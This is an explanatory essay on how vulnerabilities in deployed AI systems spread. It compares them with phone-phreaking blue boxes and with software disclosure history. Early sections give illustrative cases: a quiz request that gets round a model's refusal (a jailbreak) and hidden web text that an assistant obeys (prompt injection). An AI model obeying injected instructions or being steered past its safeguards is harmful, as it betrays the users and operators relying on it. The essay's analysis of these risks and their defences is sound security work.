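# How vulnerabilities found in deployed AI systems spread among independent users, developers and attackers

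## Vulnerabilities in AI systems and the stages of their spread

A vulnerability in an AI system is a condition that lets someone break the system's security or safety rules. The word comes from software security, where it mostly means a mistake in program code that lets an intruder read private files or take over a machine. In AI systems it also covers weaknesses in how a model responds to language. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. An exploit against an AI model can be a paragraph of ordinary English that anyone can copy and paste.

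Much writing on AI uses the broader term "flaw". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone meant harm. A chatbot that insults customers unprompted has a flaw, and it also has a vulnerability if a stranger can make it insult them on demand.

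After someone finds a vulnerability, more people learn about it while developers and operators repair more systems. The damage depends largely on which happens faster.

### The parts of a deployed AI system

Suppose a town library offers its readers an AI assistant. The assistant is built on a model, a computer program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs. The library has also written a page of instructions, usually called a system prompt, for the model to be polite and keep to the subject of books. The model receives these instructions before each conversation, and readers do not see them. The assistant also has safeguards, meaning any measures against misuse: training the model to refuse certain requests, limits on who may use it, monitoring of accounts, and classifiers, which are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous.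 The assistant can search the catalogue and send email through connected tools. The rest is conventional software, such as the web page, the login system and the code that carries messages between the parts.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, add document retrieval, long-term memory and human operators to this list. They argue that the risk comes from the whole system and cannot be assessed by examining the model alone. They also advise designers to assume that outsiders can recover a system prompt, and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

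An agent is an assistant that can act through its tools, for example by running code or sending email. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that the term has no settled definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. A plugin is an add-on, often from an outside programmer, that gives a model or agent a new tool or source of data.

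### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and ordinary bugs

The library's assistant refuses to reveal how detective novels end, but when a reader asks it for a quiz about a novel with an answer key, the key names the murderer. The reader's request is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. The weakness lies in the model and its safeguards, which blocked the direct question but not the quiz request. A wording that revealed the ending of almost any novel would be a universal jailbreak, one that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. It is far more useful to other people because they can reuse it.

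Next, the library asks its assistant to compile a monthly reading list from publishers' websites. One publisher has added a line in white letters on a white background, telling any AI that reads the page to put its new novel first, and the assistant obeys. This is prompt injection, in which a system follows instructions hidden in material that it reads. The user of a jailbreak is the attacker. In prompt injection the user is usually the victim, and the attacker may never have touched the user's system. (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use the term more broadly, for instructions typed in directly as well, and call the hidden variety "indirect".)

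OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world prompt injection attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating a person into making a mistake. In a post on defending its Atlas browser, OpenAI lists many places where attackers can plant an injection, including emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages.

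The last example is an ordinary software bug in an AI product, and exploiting it takes no trickery with language. A plugin fetches cover images for the catalogue, but its programmer forgot to check which folder a request refers to, so anyone who types the right address gets the staff holiday rota. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies vulnerabilities by whether an action of the model triggers them, and criticizes earlier collections for mixing the two groups. Many weaknesses have features of both, as when a hidden instruction leads an agent to call a badly written tool.

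*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) sets out two positions on whether vulnerabilities in AI systems need a category of their own. On one view they do, because they exploit rules that a model inferred from data and that no programmer wrote down. On the other, the mechanism hardly matters, and a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whichever component it exploited. The second view seems right for judging harm, but the mechanism matters a good deal for judging how long a weakness will last.

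The reason is that the repairs differ. A programmer can fix the image plugin and then check that the flaw is gone. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can remove the cause of that attack because a database can keep commands strictly separate from data. A language model doesn't separate them. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, including both the library's request and the publisher's hidden line. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and that designers should limit what a system can do when an injection succeeds.

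Improving models therefore tends to lower attackers' success rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) plots developers' own figures for the rate at which prompt injection succeeded within ten attempts against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The rate fell over the period but remained relatively high.

The harm a vulnerability can do also depends on what the model is connected to. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a jailbreak of a chatbot without tools yields forbidden text, while the same jailbreak of a connected agent can become an order to read, write, send or execute something.

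### From discovery to survival

A weakness can pass through eight stages.

1. Discovery: someone finds it, by accident, by deliberate testing or by comparing an old version of a program with a repaired one.
2. Private use: the finder, or a small circle, uses it and keeps quiet.
3. Report: someone tells the developer. Under coordinated disclosure, a custom that grew up in software security, the finder then holds back publication until a fix exists or an agreed delay runs out.
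4. Publication: a description, or the exploit itself, becomes public.
5. Packaging: someone turns the exploit into a tool or template that works for people who do not understand it.
6. Automated attack: programs search for vulnerable systems and attack them, with nobody choosing the individual targets.
7. Repair: the developer changes the model, a safeguard or the code, and operators install the change where they have to.
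8. Survival: the weakness persists on systems that nobody has repaired.

The list resembles the life cycle that Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* describes for vulnerabilities in conventional software. Rescorla warns that the events need not happen in order, and the same is true here. If a researcher finds the weakness and reports it straight to the developer, there is no private use. If a criminal finds it, private use comes first, and the developer may learn of the problem only when a victim notices an attack. A vulnerability that attackers use before its developer knows of it or has a fix is called a zero-day.

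*Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, separates six events: the developer learns of the vulnerability, a fix is ready, operators deploy the fix, the public learns of the vulnerability, an exploit becomes public, and someone observes an attack. CERT/CC's companion page, *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD*, uses a few rules to reduce the 720 possible orders of these events to 70. A developer must know of a problem before fixing it, and a fix must exist before anyone deploys it. The public must learn of the vulnerability before an exploit becomes public or immediately afterwards, and the developer must learn of it before the public does or immediately afterwards. In the best of the remaining orders, operators deploy the fix before the public learns of the vulnerability. In the worst, attacks come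 first and the developer learns of the vulnerability only after the public does.

A vulnerability can also skip stages. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) observes that attackers never use many of the flaws for which exploit code is public, and that many attacks rely on code that was never published. Publication of exploit code is therefore a poor proxy for attack. Packaging exploits into tools seems to matter more. Rescorla cites earlier measurements by Browne and colleagues in which intrusions stayed relatively low while only a description of the flaw circulated, and rose dramatically once tools appeared.

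It is hard to establish afterwards whether a vulnerability was patched or exploited first. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected 3,758 software vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found a dated record of a patch for only 590. After they removed bulk catalogue entries and pairs of dates that they could not put in order, evidence of the patch came first in 307 cases and evidence of exploitation came first in 59, where the median gap was 7.6 days. The true order remains uncertain because most of the exploitation dates record when a catalogue listed the vulnerability, which can be long after the first attack.

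People learn of a weakness either by copying, when someone else passes it on, or by rediscovery, when they find it independently. Secrecy slows copying but has no effect on rediscovery. Rescorla gives a simple upper bound on the chance of rediscovery. Suppose that a program contains V_all vulnerabilities, that people find V_found of them during its life, and that each remaining one is equally likely to be found next. The chance that a second person finds a particular vulnerability is then at most V_found / V_all. If a program has a thousand vulnerabilities and people find fifty of them during its life, the bound is 5%.

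The weak point is the assumption of equal likelihood. Rescorla defends it by arguing that different researchers probe different sections of a program, but concedes that if everyone found vulnerabilities in the same order, someone else would soon find an unreported one. People who search the same target with the same methods come closer to finding vulnerabilities in the same order. A jailbreak found on one AI model also often works on others, so a single copy or rediscovery can affect several developers at once.

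### Attackers who know and systems still open

Two quantities make it possible to compare very different cases. Let K(t) be the number of actors able to use a given weakness at time t. Let U(t) be the share of affected systems still vulnerable to it, from 1 when all of them are to 0 when none is. Exposure up to time T is their product added up over time:

E(T) = ∫₀ᵀ K(t) · U(t) dt

This reasoning follows Rescorla, who treats the rate of intrusions as the interaction between attackers' interest in a vulnerability and the number of vulnerable machines. Discovery raises K, the number of actors able to exploit the vulnerability, from zero to one. K stays small while the exploit is used privately and rises when it is published and packaged. Repair lowers U, the number of systems still vulnerable. Automation can increase the damage without changing K or U, because each actor can attack more targets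 in a day. K seldom falls, because it counts only ability, and people who lose interest in an exploit still know how to use it.

How U falls depends on who has to act. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or another provider, and users reach it over the internet. One change to those servers reaches every user, so U can drop from 1 to near 0 in an afternoon if the change works. CERT/CC says that a provider running its own service can deploy a fix without telling anyone, whereas a supplier of installed software must normally announce the fix first.

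With self-hosted software, which includes many agent programs and plugins, each operator has to learn of a fix and install it. The patching lag is the time between when a fix becomes available and when it is installed. Rescorla describes the decline in vulnerable machines as usually very slow, with substantial numbers still vulnerable months after disclosure, and somewhat faster when attacks are intense. Attackers also learn where to look from the announcement that starts U falling, so K may jump on the same day.

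An open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, so anyone can download, run and alter a copy. The developer can release a better version, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the update helps only where downstream developers choose to adopt it, and that nobody can retract the original. Download sites can delete their copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual misusers but a weak one to determined people, who can find the model elsewhere or keep their own copies.

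Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that 1,000 actors learn of a weakness on the day it is published and K stays at 1,000. The provider of a hosted model repairs it completely after two days. Operators of self-hosted software halve the vulnerable share every 30 days. Users of an open-weight model replace 60% of copies at once and never replace the rest.

| Form of deployment | Exposure after 30 days (actor-days) | Exposure after one year (actor-days) |
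|---|---:|---:|
| Hosted model | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Self-hosted software | 21,600 | 43,300 |
| Open-weight model | 12,000 | 146,000 |

The open-weight model looks better than the self-hosted software in the first month and much worse by the end of the year, because the model's U never reaches zero.

The product does not capture the risk from jailbreaks, though. Prompt injection and ordinary bugs harm the people who run vulnerable systems, so the share of systems still open is a fair guide to the number of possible victims. Someone with a jailbreak needs only one system that answers, and an old copy of an open-weight model will still do so after everyone else has upgraded. Altered copies make this worse because, as Tse and colleagues note, one person can strip out a model's safeguards and pass the result to many users, who then need no exploit.

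A single product can also have several values of U. If the library rents a hosted model and runs the image plugin on its own server, the model's provider may stop the quiz trick overnight, while the holiday rota stays open until a staff member installs an update.

Public records don't show K or U directly. Private users of an exploit have reason to hide, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy leave the date of installation out of their calculations because each organisation keeps it private. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see who is running it. Most measurements therefore rely on substitutes, such as the date when an exploit became public, the first attack was noticed, or a fix was released.

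## How free-calling methods spread through the telephone network, 1954–2006

In the 1960s and 1970s, people across the United States learned to make free long-distance calls by playing the telephone company's control tones into the mouthpiece. The most devoted called themselves phone phreaks. They were often teenagers, and many were blind. Engineers could describe a fix for this weakness before anyone found the first device built to exploit it, but the last vulnerable circuits stayed in use until 2006.

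### Control tones on the speech channel

AT&T and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, ran most of the American network. A long-distance call travelled over trunks, the circuits that join one exchange to another. The switches at each end exchanged signals showing whether a trunk was free, when a call had begun and which number to ring. On most long trunks the equipment sent these signals as audible tones over the same circuit as the conversation, which engineers call in-band signalling.

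Two papers in Bell's technical journal together described the signaling system. *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling* (Weaver and Newell, 1954) explained that an idle trunk carried a steady tone, at 2,600 cycles per second in the newer version. The equipment removed the tone when a call took the trunk and restored it when the call ended. *Signaling Systems for Control of Telephone Switching* (Breen and Dahlbom, 1960) included a table of the tones for each digit. Each digit was a pair of tones drawn from a set of six, and two more pairs marked the start and end of a number.

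A caller who could make these tones could control the switches. The caller first dialled a free number, and the local exchange, which did the billing, recorded a free call. The caller then played a tone of 2,600 cycles per second. The distant switch treated the trunk as idle and dropped the call but, as Smith explains in *the dangers of in-band signalling*, the local equipment still registered a call in progress. When the tone stopped, the distant switch registered a new call and waited for digits. The caller could then play the digits for any number in the network, and the billing record would still show a free call.

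Bell's engineers had chosen this arrangement largely because it was cheap. Breen and Dahlbom point out that any circuit good enough for speech could also carry the tones, whereas separate signalling channels needed an economic justification. Some Bell equipment already signalled at 3,700 cycles per second, just above the speech band, where voices could not interfere.

Both articles treat imitation of the tones as accidental. Weaver and Newell picked a high frequency because speech rarely imitates it, and added a guard circuit that opposed the signal whenever other frequencies were present. In one series of observations, they logged 69 false signals, 48 caused by speech and two by adults whistling. The guard worked against speech because speech mixes many frequencies, but it offered hardly any protection against someone who made the tone on purpose, since a pure whistle at the right pitch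 contains few other frequencies.

### Separate discoveries and a shared line

The information was public from the start. In *Some Historical Documents*, on his site Exploding the Phone, the phone phreaking historian Phil Lapsley lists a 1949 paper as the first public description of the digit tones that he knows of. The 1960 article became the famous one, and in *The FBI File of Yipl/TAP* the archivist Jason Scott cites Lapsley on the article's reputation as the document that gave away "the keys to the kingdom".

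Several people found the weakness independently. In *Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (Rosenbaum, 1971), Joe Engressia, who was blind and had perfect pitch, said that he was eight when he whistled along to a recorded message and the line clicked off. He called the switch room to ask why. In 1967 a Harvard student worked out how to make free calls using the telephone company's own materials, according to Publishers Weekly's review of Lapsley's *Exploding the Phone*. A year later, an inventor Rosenbaum calls Al Gilbertson found the frequencies in a journal in an engineering library and had a working tone generator about twelve hours later.

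Soon more people were learning free-calling methods from others than discovering them independently, and an earlier trick had prepared the way. Telephone exchanges had pairs of test numbers, which phreaks called loop-arounds, that let two callers talk to each other without charge. Mark Bernay (a pseudonym) worked these out from old issues of an equipment maker's journal, then found that dozens of friends of a boy in Long Beach were already using them. In about 1966 he began travelling up the West Coast, leaving stickers in phone books with a number to call for a recorded explanation. Hardly anyone called until two girls in Oregon told their friends. A boy in Seattle learned the trick from the recording and told a blind friend, who taught it at a winter camp for blind children in Los Angeles. The campers took it home to towns across the West, and a year later another boy took it to a summer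 camp in Vermont.

Loop-arounds mattered more as free meeting places than as a way to save on calls. The largest meeting place was the "2111" conference, on an unused test circuit in Vancouver, where for months phreaks could find others to talk to at any hour. Experienced members connected beginners who could not yet make the tones. The conference closed on 1 April 1971, when the exchange changed its equipment.

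The company's own actions also brought phreaks together. In about 1968 it exposed Engressia for whistling to make free calls for fellow students in Florida, and newspapers reported the story. Groups in Los Angeles, Seattle, New York and elsewhere, some of which had never heard of each other, began to call him. He passed their numbers around, and Rosenbaum reports that within a year they had become a national underground. Phreaks from Seattle, Florida, New York and California also began calling Gilbertson on the evening that news of his activities reached the papers.

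### From a whistle to a product

Few people can whistle an exact pitch, and whistling could not produce two tones at once. The blue box, a small tone generator with a dozen or so buttons, let people make the tones without that skill. It was named after the colour of the first one that Bell found, in 1961, according to Gum and Oxford's *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article in AT&T's own magazine from about 1978. Phreaks who could not build a box circulated a list of the electric organ notes that matched the digit tones, or posted each other recordings of the tones on cassette.

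John Draper, an engineer who took the name Captain Crunch from a breakfast cereal, became the best-known phreak because a toy whistle from the cereal box happened to produce a tone of 2,600 cycles per second. Rosenbaum quotes Draper as saying that he learned of the network's weakness from blind youngsters who wanted him to build them a device. Rosenbaum does not name the person who discovered the whistle's tone, although popular accounts often credit Draper.

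Gilbertson told Rosenbaum that he sold boxes for $1,500 each, and that a front man for a Las Vegas gambling syndicate had ordered a thousand at $300 each before legal trouble ended the deal. As a seller, Gilbertson may have exaggerated, and Rosenbaum could not verify another of his boasts. But his story fits AT&T's account, in which many of the early major offenders had ties to organised crime.

Rosenbaum's article appeared in *Esquire* in October 1971 and brought the subject to a national audience. Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak read it, then built and sold blue boxes before they founded Apple. They made about $6,000, according to the introduction to Slate's reprint of the article. Also in 1971, activists in New York started a newsletter, *YIPL*, later renamed *TAP*, which printed free-calling methods for subscribers who might never have met a phreak. In January 1976 the *Wall Street Journal*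 ran a front-page story on the spread of blue boxes to the well-off.

Nobody knows how many people used free-calling methods. Gum and Oxford report 160 arrests, 144 convictions and 168 blue boxes seized in 1976, but these figures reflect investigators' activity more than the number of users. They put the Bell System's losses from all long-distance fraud at $27 million in a year. Most of the provable losses came from simple deceptions such as invalid credit card numbers. Electronic devices accounted for about $1 million a year in provable losses, though Gum and Oxford add that the true figure might be many times greater. It is also debatable whether free calls were losses at all, since many phreaks would never have paid to call a recorded weather report in Tokyo, and a phreak interviewed in the same magazine argued that calls on idle trunks at night cost the company nothing extra.

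### Monitoring, prosecution and the control of information

AT&T began by secretly measuring the fraud. Gum and Oxford describe automatic test units that Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s to check trunks for fraud, with privacy as "a prime consideration". But according to Lapsley's research, summarised in *News, Updates, and Events* on Exploding the Phone, a monitoring project called Greenstar tapped some 33 million calls and recorded 1.5 million of them.

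Prosecuting individual phreaks did not eliminate the methods they had taught others. Engressia was arrested in Memphis and convicted of theft of services, which McHarry (1971) covered in *Original phone freak still a pain to Ma Bell*. On 8 May 1972 FBI agents and company security men arrested Draper. Yet Rosenbaum's *Phone Phreak Convention* (1973) described a gathering at a New York hotel where phreaks wearing false noses and Lone Ranger masks swapped methods. The phreak in AT&T's magazine said he had kept quiet until his arrest. Afterwards he helped supply *TAP* with information, because he wanted it "spread thin" so that less pressure fell on any one person.

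The company also tried to restrict the information. Gilbertson claimed that Bell had the revealing issue of its journal withdrawn from engineering libraries, but only after phreaks had copied the frequencies and one had recorded them in a talking book for the blind. By the late 1970s, 35 states prohibited mere possession of a toll fraud device, and AT&T was supporting a federal law that would have banned making them, selling them or publishing advertisements for them. According to the phreak in AT&T's magazine, *TAP* could still legally print instructions in New York.

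Small technical repairs did not always last. Rosenbaum watched a blind sixteen-year-old pose as a telephone worker in Tulsa and talk a switchman in Detroit into reopening a loop-around that the company had closed. Phreaks who wanted to help had no accepted way to do so. Engressia rang switching offices three times about a fault that stopped callers in two states from reaching certain numbers in New Hampshire, and the staff got angry with him. The phreak in AT&T's magazine said the company had turned down all his offers to work as a consultant.

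### The separate channel

AT&T fixed the underlying weakness by taking the control signals off the speech circuit. Breen and Dahlbom had mentioned in 1960 that high-speed data links could carry the signals for large groups of trunks. AT&T introduced such a system, common channel interoffice signalling, in 1976. Computer-controlled switches exchanged their messages over a data link that callers could not reach, so a tone on the speech circuit no longer worked as a control signal.

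The new system was deliberately installed slowly. The *Bell System Technical Journal* (1978), which devoted an issue to it, described an "evolutionary transition" that would start with the long-distance network and reach local exchanges later. Fraud does not seem to have determined the pace. A companion history, *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (1978), judged that the old methods had generally performed adequately and attributed the change to the need for faster signalling and far greater capacity. Gilbertson had guessed in 1971 that a cure would take "a few billion dollars and twenty years". If his guess at the cost was even roughly right, preventing provable losses of $1 million a year could not have paid for it.

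The switches at both ends of a trunk also had to support the new system. Many were electromechanical and could not, and the network included some 1,900 independent telephone companies besides Bell. Breen and Dahlbom had foreseen the "economic strains" of "fitting tomorrow's plans to today's plant". Phreaks had long favoured the independents' exchanges as a way into the Bell System. Like the user of a jailbreak, a free caller needed only one route that still worked. The last trunks in the continental United States that responded to the 2,600-cycle tone served Wawina, a tiny community in Minnesota. The local company replaced them in June 2006, 30 years after the first separate channel and 45 years after Bell found the first blue box.

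### The comparison with prompt injection

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) argues in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in its input, repeats the telephone network's mistake of sending data and commands over one path. AT&T could change its tones or try to keep them secret, but it could not stop the whole class of attack until it separated data from commands. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, also compares attacks on language models to in-band telephone signalling.

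The comparison explains why filters work less well than hoped. Weaver and Newell's guard circuit was designed to distinguish real signals from imitations by their sound, but it failed when people imitated the signals well. Schneier describes AI developers training other models to recognise injected instructions, and notes that attackers can target those models too.

The comparison with the telephone network breaks down when it comes to the fix, as Schneier acknowledges. A telephone switch does not need to process the conversation it carries, so engineers could move the commands to a separate channel without losing anything. A language model has to read an email to summarise it, and the email's words should affect the summary. Sending the user's request through a separate channel would not help because, as David C pointed out, the model processes both texts together. Schneier expects that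 a researcher will someday find a way to separate commands from content, but he offers no method.

Unlike prompts, the telephone tones were few and exact, and a list of them copied in 1960 still worked on some trunks decades later. Schneier observes that developers can easily block an individual prompt injection once they know of it, but that the possible variations are endless. A copied prompt may therefore soon stop working while the general technique behind it stays useful. Phreaking was also closer to a jailbreak than to an injection that harms the user, because the phreak was the caller and the company was the victim.

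Bell had a complete fix by 1976 but needed decades to install it everywhere, whereas developers of hosted models can install a change in an afternoon but have no complete fix. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats prompt injection as the first of seven steps in an attack. Later steps include gaining further privileges and spreading to other systems. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2026), the paper advises defenders to assume that the first step will succeed and to block the later ones, partly by restricting what an agent may do. In its fraud detection, AT&T also accepted that some callers would get through, but it could catch them afterwards without much loss because most had taken only the price of a call. A compromised agent with access to a company's email can do far more damage before anyone checks the records.

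## How software vulnerabilities spread and were disclosed, 1988–2024

Phone phreaks had no office where they could report a fault, and computer users had none until 1988. In November of that year Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. It slowed or stopped thousands of computers on the early internet, and administrators had no central place to turn to while they worked out a defence. In response, the US Defense Department's research agency arranged within weeks for CERT/CC to open at Carnegie Mellon University as a permanent point of contact.

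### From private reports to deadlines

CERT/CC took reports in private, passed them to the software's vendor and published an advisory, usually once a fix existed. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000), two of whose three authors worked at CERT/CC, describes the sequence the centre preferred, in which a carefully limited disclosure is followed by a correction and then a public advisory. In that sequence, nobody writes an attack program and the vulnerability soon dies out, but the paper adds that its authors rarely saw this happen.

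Many researchers disliked the arrangement because a vendor could take as long as it liked to act on a private report, and administrators could not guard against a weakness they did not know about. Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993, gave these researchers an alternative. Members posted what a vulnerability was, how to exploit it and how to fix it, a practice known as full disclosure. Administrators and intruders could read these posts at the same time. The list also carried news of attacks. In July 2001, just after the Code Red worm had spread through the internet's web servers, the security researcher Stuart Staniford published an estimate of the worm's speed there.

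Coordinated disclosure with a deadline developed as a compromise that gives vendors time to write and test a fix but pressures them not to put it off indefinitely. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, adopted a 90-day limit in 2014. CyberScoop, a security news site, later described 90 days as the conventional deadline.

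Money gave finders another reason to report vulnerabilities. Under a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities to it. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) lists some early prices. Two security firms ran programmes that paid up to $10,000 for an exploit and accounted for 10% of the vulnerabilities disclosed between 2000 and 2007. Google offered prizes of up to $60,000 for attacks on its Chrome browser. On the secretive but legal market for unpublished exploits, an attack on a popular system could sell for more than $100,000, and industry sources put the top price at $250,000. Some buyers paid in instalments that stopped if the vendor issued a patch, which gave the seller a financial interest in keeping the vulnerability secret.

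### The case for publication and the case for secrecy

According to Arbaugh and colleagues, the argument over disclosure began with CERT/CC's first advisory. People who favoured publication believed that intruders already had the information and only administrators lacked it. If so, secrecy protects only the intruders. Publication also embarrasses slow vendors into acting and lets users switch off a vulnerable service before a patch exists. In a 2000 essay that Linux Today excerpted, Schneier called the period of danger a "window of exposure". It stays open until a patch exists and users have installed it, so silence alone does not close it.

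The best case for secrecy is that a working description of a weakness is most useful to people who could never have discovered it themselves, and they far outnumber those who could. In the exposure formula, publication raises K(t), the number of actors able to attack, within a day, while U(t), the share of systems still vulnerable, falls over months. If nobody else was likely to find the weakness soon, publishing it creates a much larger danger than the one it removes.

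Bilge and Dumitras point out that most participants in both camps accept that disclosure increases attacks. Supporters of full disclosure rely on the threat of those attacks to make vendors patch faster. The two camps disagree about whether faster patches are worth the extra attacks.

There is decent evidence that disclosure leads vendors to release patches sooner. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, compared patch dates for vulnerabilities in the records of CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Faster releases do not by themselves show that disclosure improves security, because a patch protects users only once it is installed. Bilge and Dumitras found earlier researchers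 divided on the overall benefit to security. Ozment and Schechter concluded that disclosure improved it, while Rescorla, working with less data, could not find equally strong evidence.

### Attacks that came after the patch

Arbaugh and colleagues expected intrusions to climb as news of a vulnerability spread and to decline once the vendor released a patch. They tested this on CERT/CC's incident records for 1996 to 1999, choosing the three vulnerable programs with the most incidents. These were phf, a directory look-up script supplied with two popular web servers; a mail server that used the IMAP protocol; and BIND, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. The researchers read the summary of each incident and counted an intrusion only if the evidence showed that the attacker had got in through the vulnerability being studied.

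| Program | Details public | Fix available | First known attack script | Reported intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phf | 5 February 1996 | Within weeks | June 1996 | Rose sharply in August 1996 and lasted until November 1998 |
| IMAP server, first flaw | 2 March 1997 | Same day | 1 May 1997 | Lasted a year or more, counting both flaws |
| IMAP server, second flaw | 16 July 1998 | 10 July 1998 | 16 July 1998 | Formed a second wave |
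| BIND | 8 April 1998 | At about the same time | Almost two months later | Lasted about six months |

Their expectation was wrong. Patches were generally out at least a month before victims began reporting intrusions, and the number of intrusions jumped when someone released a script that automated the attack. The phf records suggest that many of the attackers understood little about the flaw. Most of the reported intruders fetched the password file, which was all the script did, although the flaw let them run any command on the server.

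In a companion study of the same records, Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues (2000), in *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations*, found that one formula fitted all three programs:

C = I + S√M

C is the total number of incidents reported, M is the time since the attacks began, and I and S are constants fitted to each case. If I is small, the total doubles each time the elapsed time quadruples, so new incidents are most frequent at the start and tail off slowly. The formula also seemed to fit two later vulnerabilities that the researchers had held back to test it. They concluded that data from the first weeks after a script appears can be used to predict the size of a wave of attacks, but not its duration.

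These records include only incidents that victims chose to report. Both attackers and administrators also lost interest in old vulnerabilities, which makes the decline look steeper than it was. The researchers picked the most heavily attacked programs, so their data cannot show how often a published script goes almost unused. Still, under-reporting is unlikely to have made a wave that began before the patch appear to begin months after it.

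Arbaugh and colleagues blamed the way organisations ran their systems, since almost every reported intrusion could have been prevented with a fix that already existed. But organisations sometimes delayed out of caution, because they wanted to test a patch before trusting it. Bilge and Dumitras cite one study that found over 10% of security patches had bugs of their own, and another that found a typical Windows user had to manage 14 separate update mechanisms.

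### Zero-day attacks before and after disclosure

CERT/CC's files contained little information about attacks that nobody had noticed. Bilge and Dumitras, who worked for the antivirus company Symantec, looked for such attacks in its records of past downloads. Symantec logged the programs, harmless or not, that customers downloaded if they had agreed to share data, and by 2012 the log covered about 300 million files on 11 million computers. The researchers identified the malicious files that exploited publicly known vulnerabilities and searched the log for the earliest download of each file. If a file had been downloaded before the vulnerability's disclosure date, they classified it as a zero-day attack.

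*Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure between 2008 and 2011. No one had previously reported zero-day attacks on 11 of them. The attacks ran for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a mean of 312 days and a median of eight months. The paper describes these durations as lower bounds, because an attack may have started before it was first logged.

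Most of the attackers used the vulnerabilities sparingly. For 15 of the 18, attacks were found on no more than 102 of the 11 million computers before disclosure. The exceptions included the vulnerabilities used by the Conficker and Stuxnet worms. Conficker reached hundreds of thousands of computers, and Stuxnet reached more than a million.

After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, depending on the vulnerability, and the number of distinct malicious files rose by a factor of 183 to 85,000. The upper figures are less reliable because the researchers measured the two periods differently. Before disclosure they counted downloads of files later known to be malicious, and afterwards they counted detections by antivirus software, which had by then been updated to detect such files. Some of the increase must come from this change in method. However, the researchers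 doubted that repackaged old exploits could explain so many new files, and thought it more likely that other criminals had reused exploits that worked.

The method also missed 24 zero-day vulnerabilities that Symantec's own analysts had identified in the same years. It could not detect attacks through web pages, exploits hidden in documents, or malicious files that changed with each copy, and an attack on a handful of organisations might not reach any computer in the sample. The 18 cases are therefore a minimum count, and they are probably not typical.

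The study's findings support both sides of the disclosure debate. Secrecy had not kept these vulnerabilities safe, since attackers had been using them for most of a year before defenders knew about them. But disclosure extended the danger from a few chosen targets to everyone who had not patched. Of the vulnerabilities disclosed in those years and later exploited in the Symantec data, 42% had exploits in circulation within 30 days of disclosure. By the mid-2020s, exploits often appeared within days or hours.

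Attackers sometimes rushed to use a vulnerability before it was disclosed, too. In the two weeks before the vulnerability used against the security company RSA in 2011 was published, someone sent the exploit file to 15 organisations, apparently to use it as much as possible while it still worked.

Public exploit records document such attacks poorly. Vulnerability databases listed an exploit release date for only four of the 18 vulnerabilities. Each date was within a day of disclosure, but working exploits for those four had already been in use for at least eight months.

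### How often two people find the same vulnerability

Whether a secret is worth keeping depends on the chance of rediscovery. In 2017 two groups of researchers published estimates that looked incompatible.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study from the American research institute RAND, analysed 207 exploits that a private group had developed between 2002 and 2016. RAND called the group BUSBY to conceal its identity and treated it as a stand-in for a government's hacking team. The study counted how many of the group's secret vulnerabilities became public through someone else's work during a fixed interval, removed those, and repeated the count for the next interval. The median share that became public was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over the whole 14 years, 40% became public. On average, a vulnerability stayed secret for 6.9 years.

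The second estimate, from *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), was higher. They collected records of 2,679 vulnerabilities, almost all of high or critical severity, from four software projects and looked for cases in which two separate parties had reported the same vulnerability.

| Software | Records | Records with an independent second report | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
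| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |
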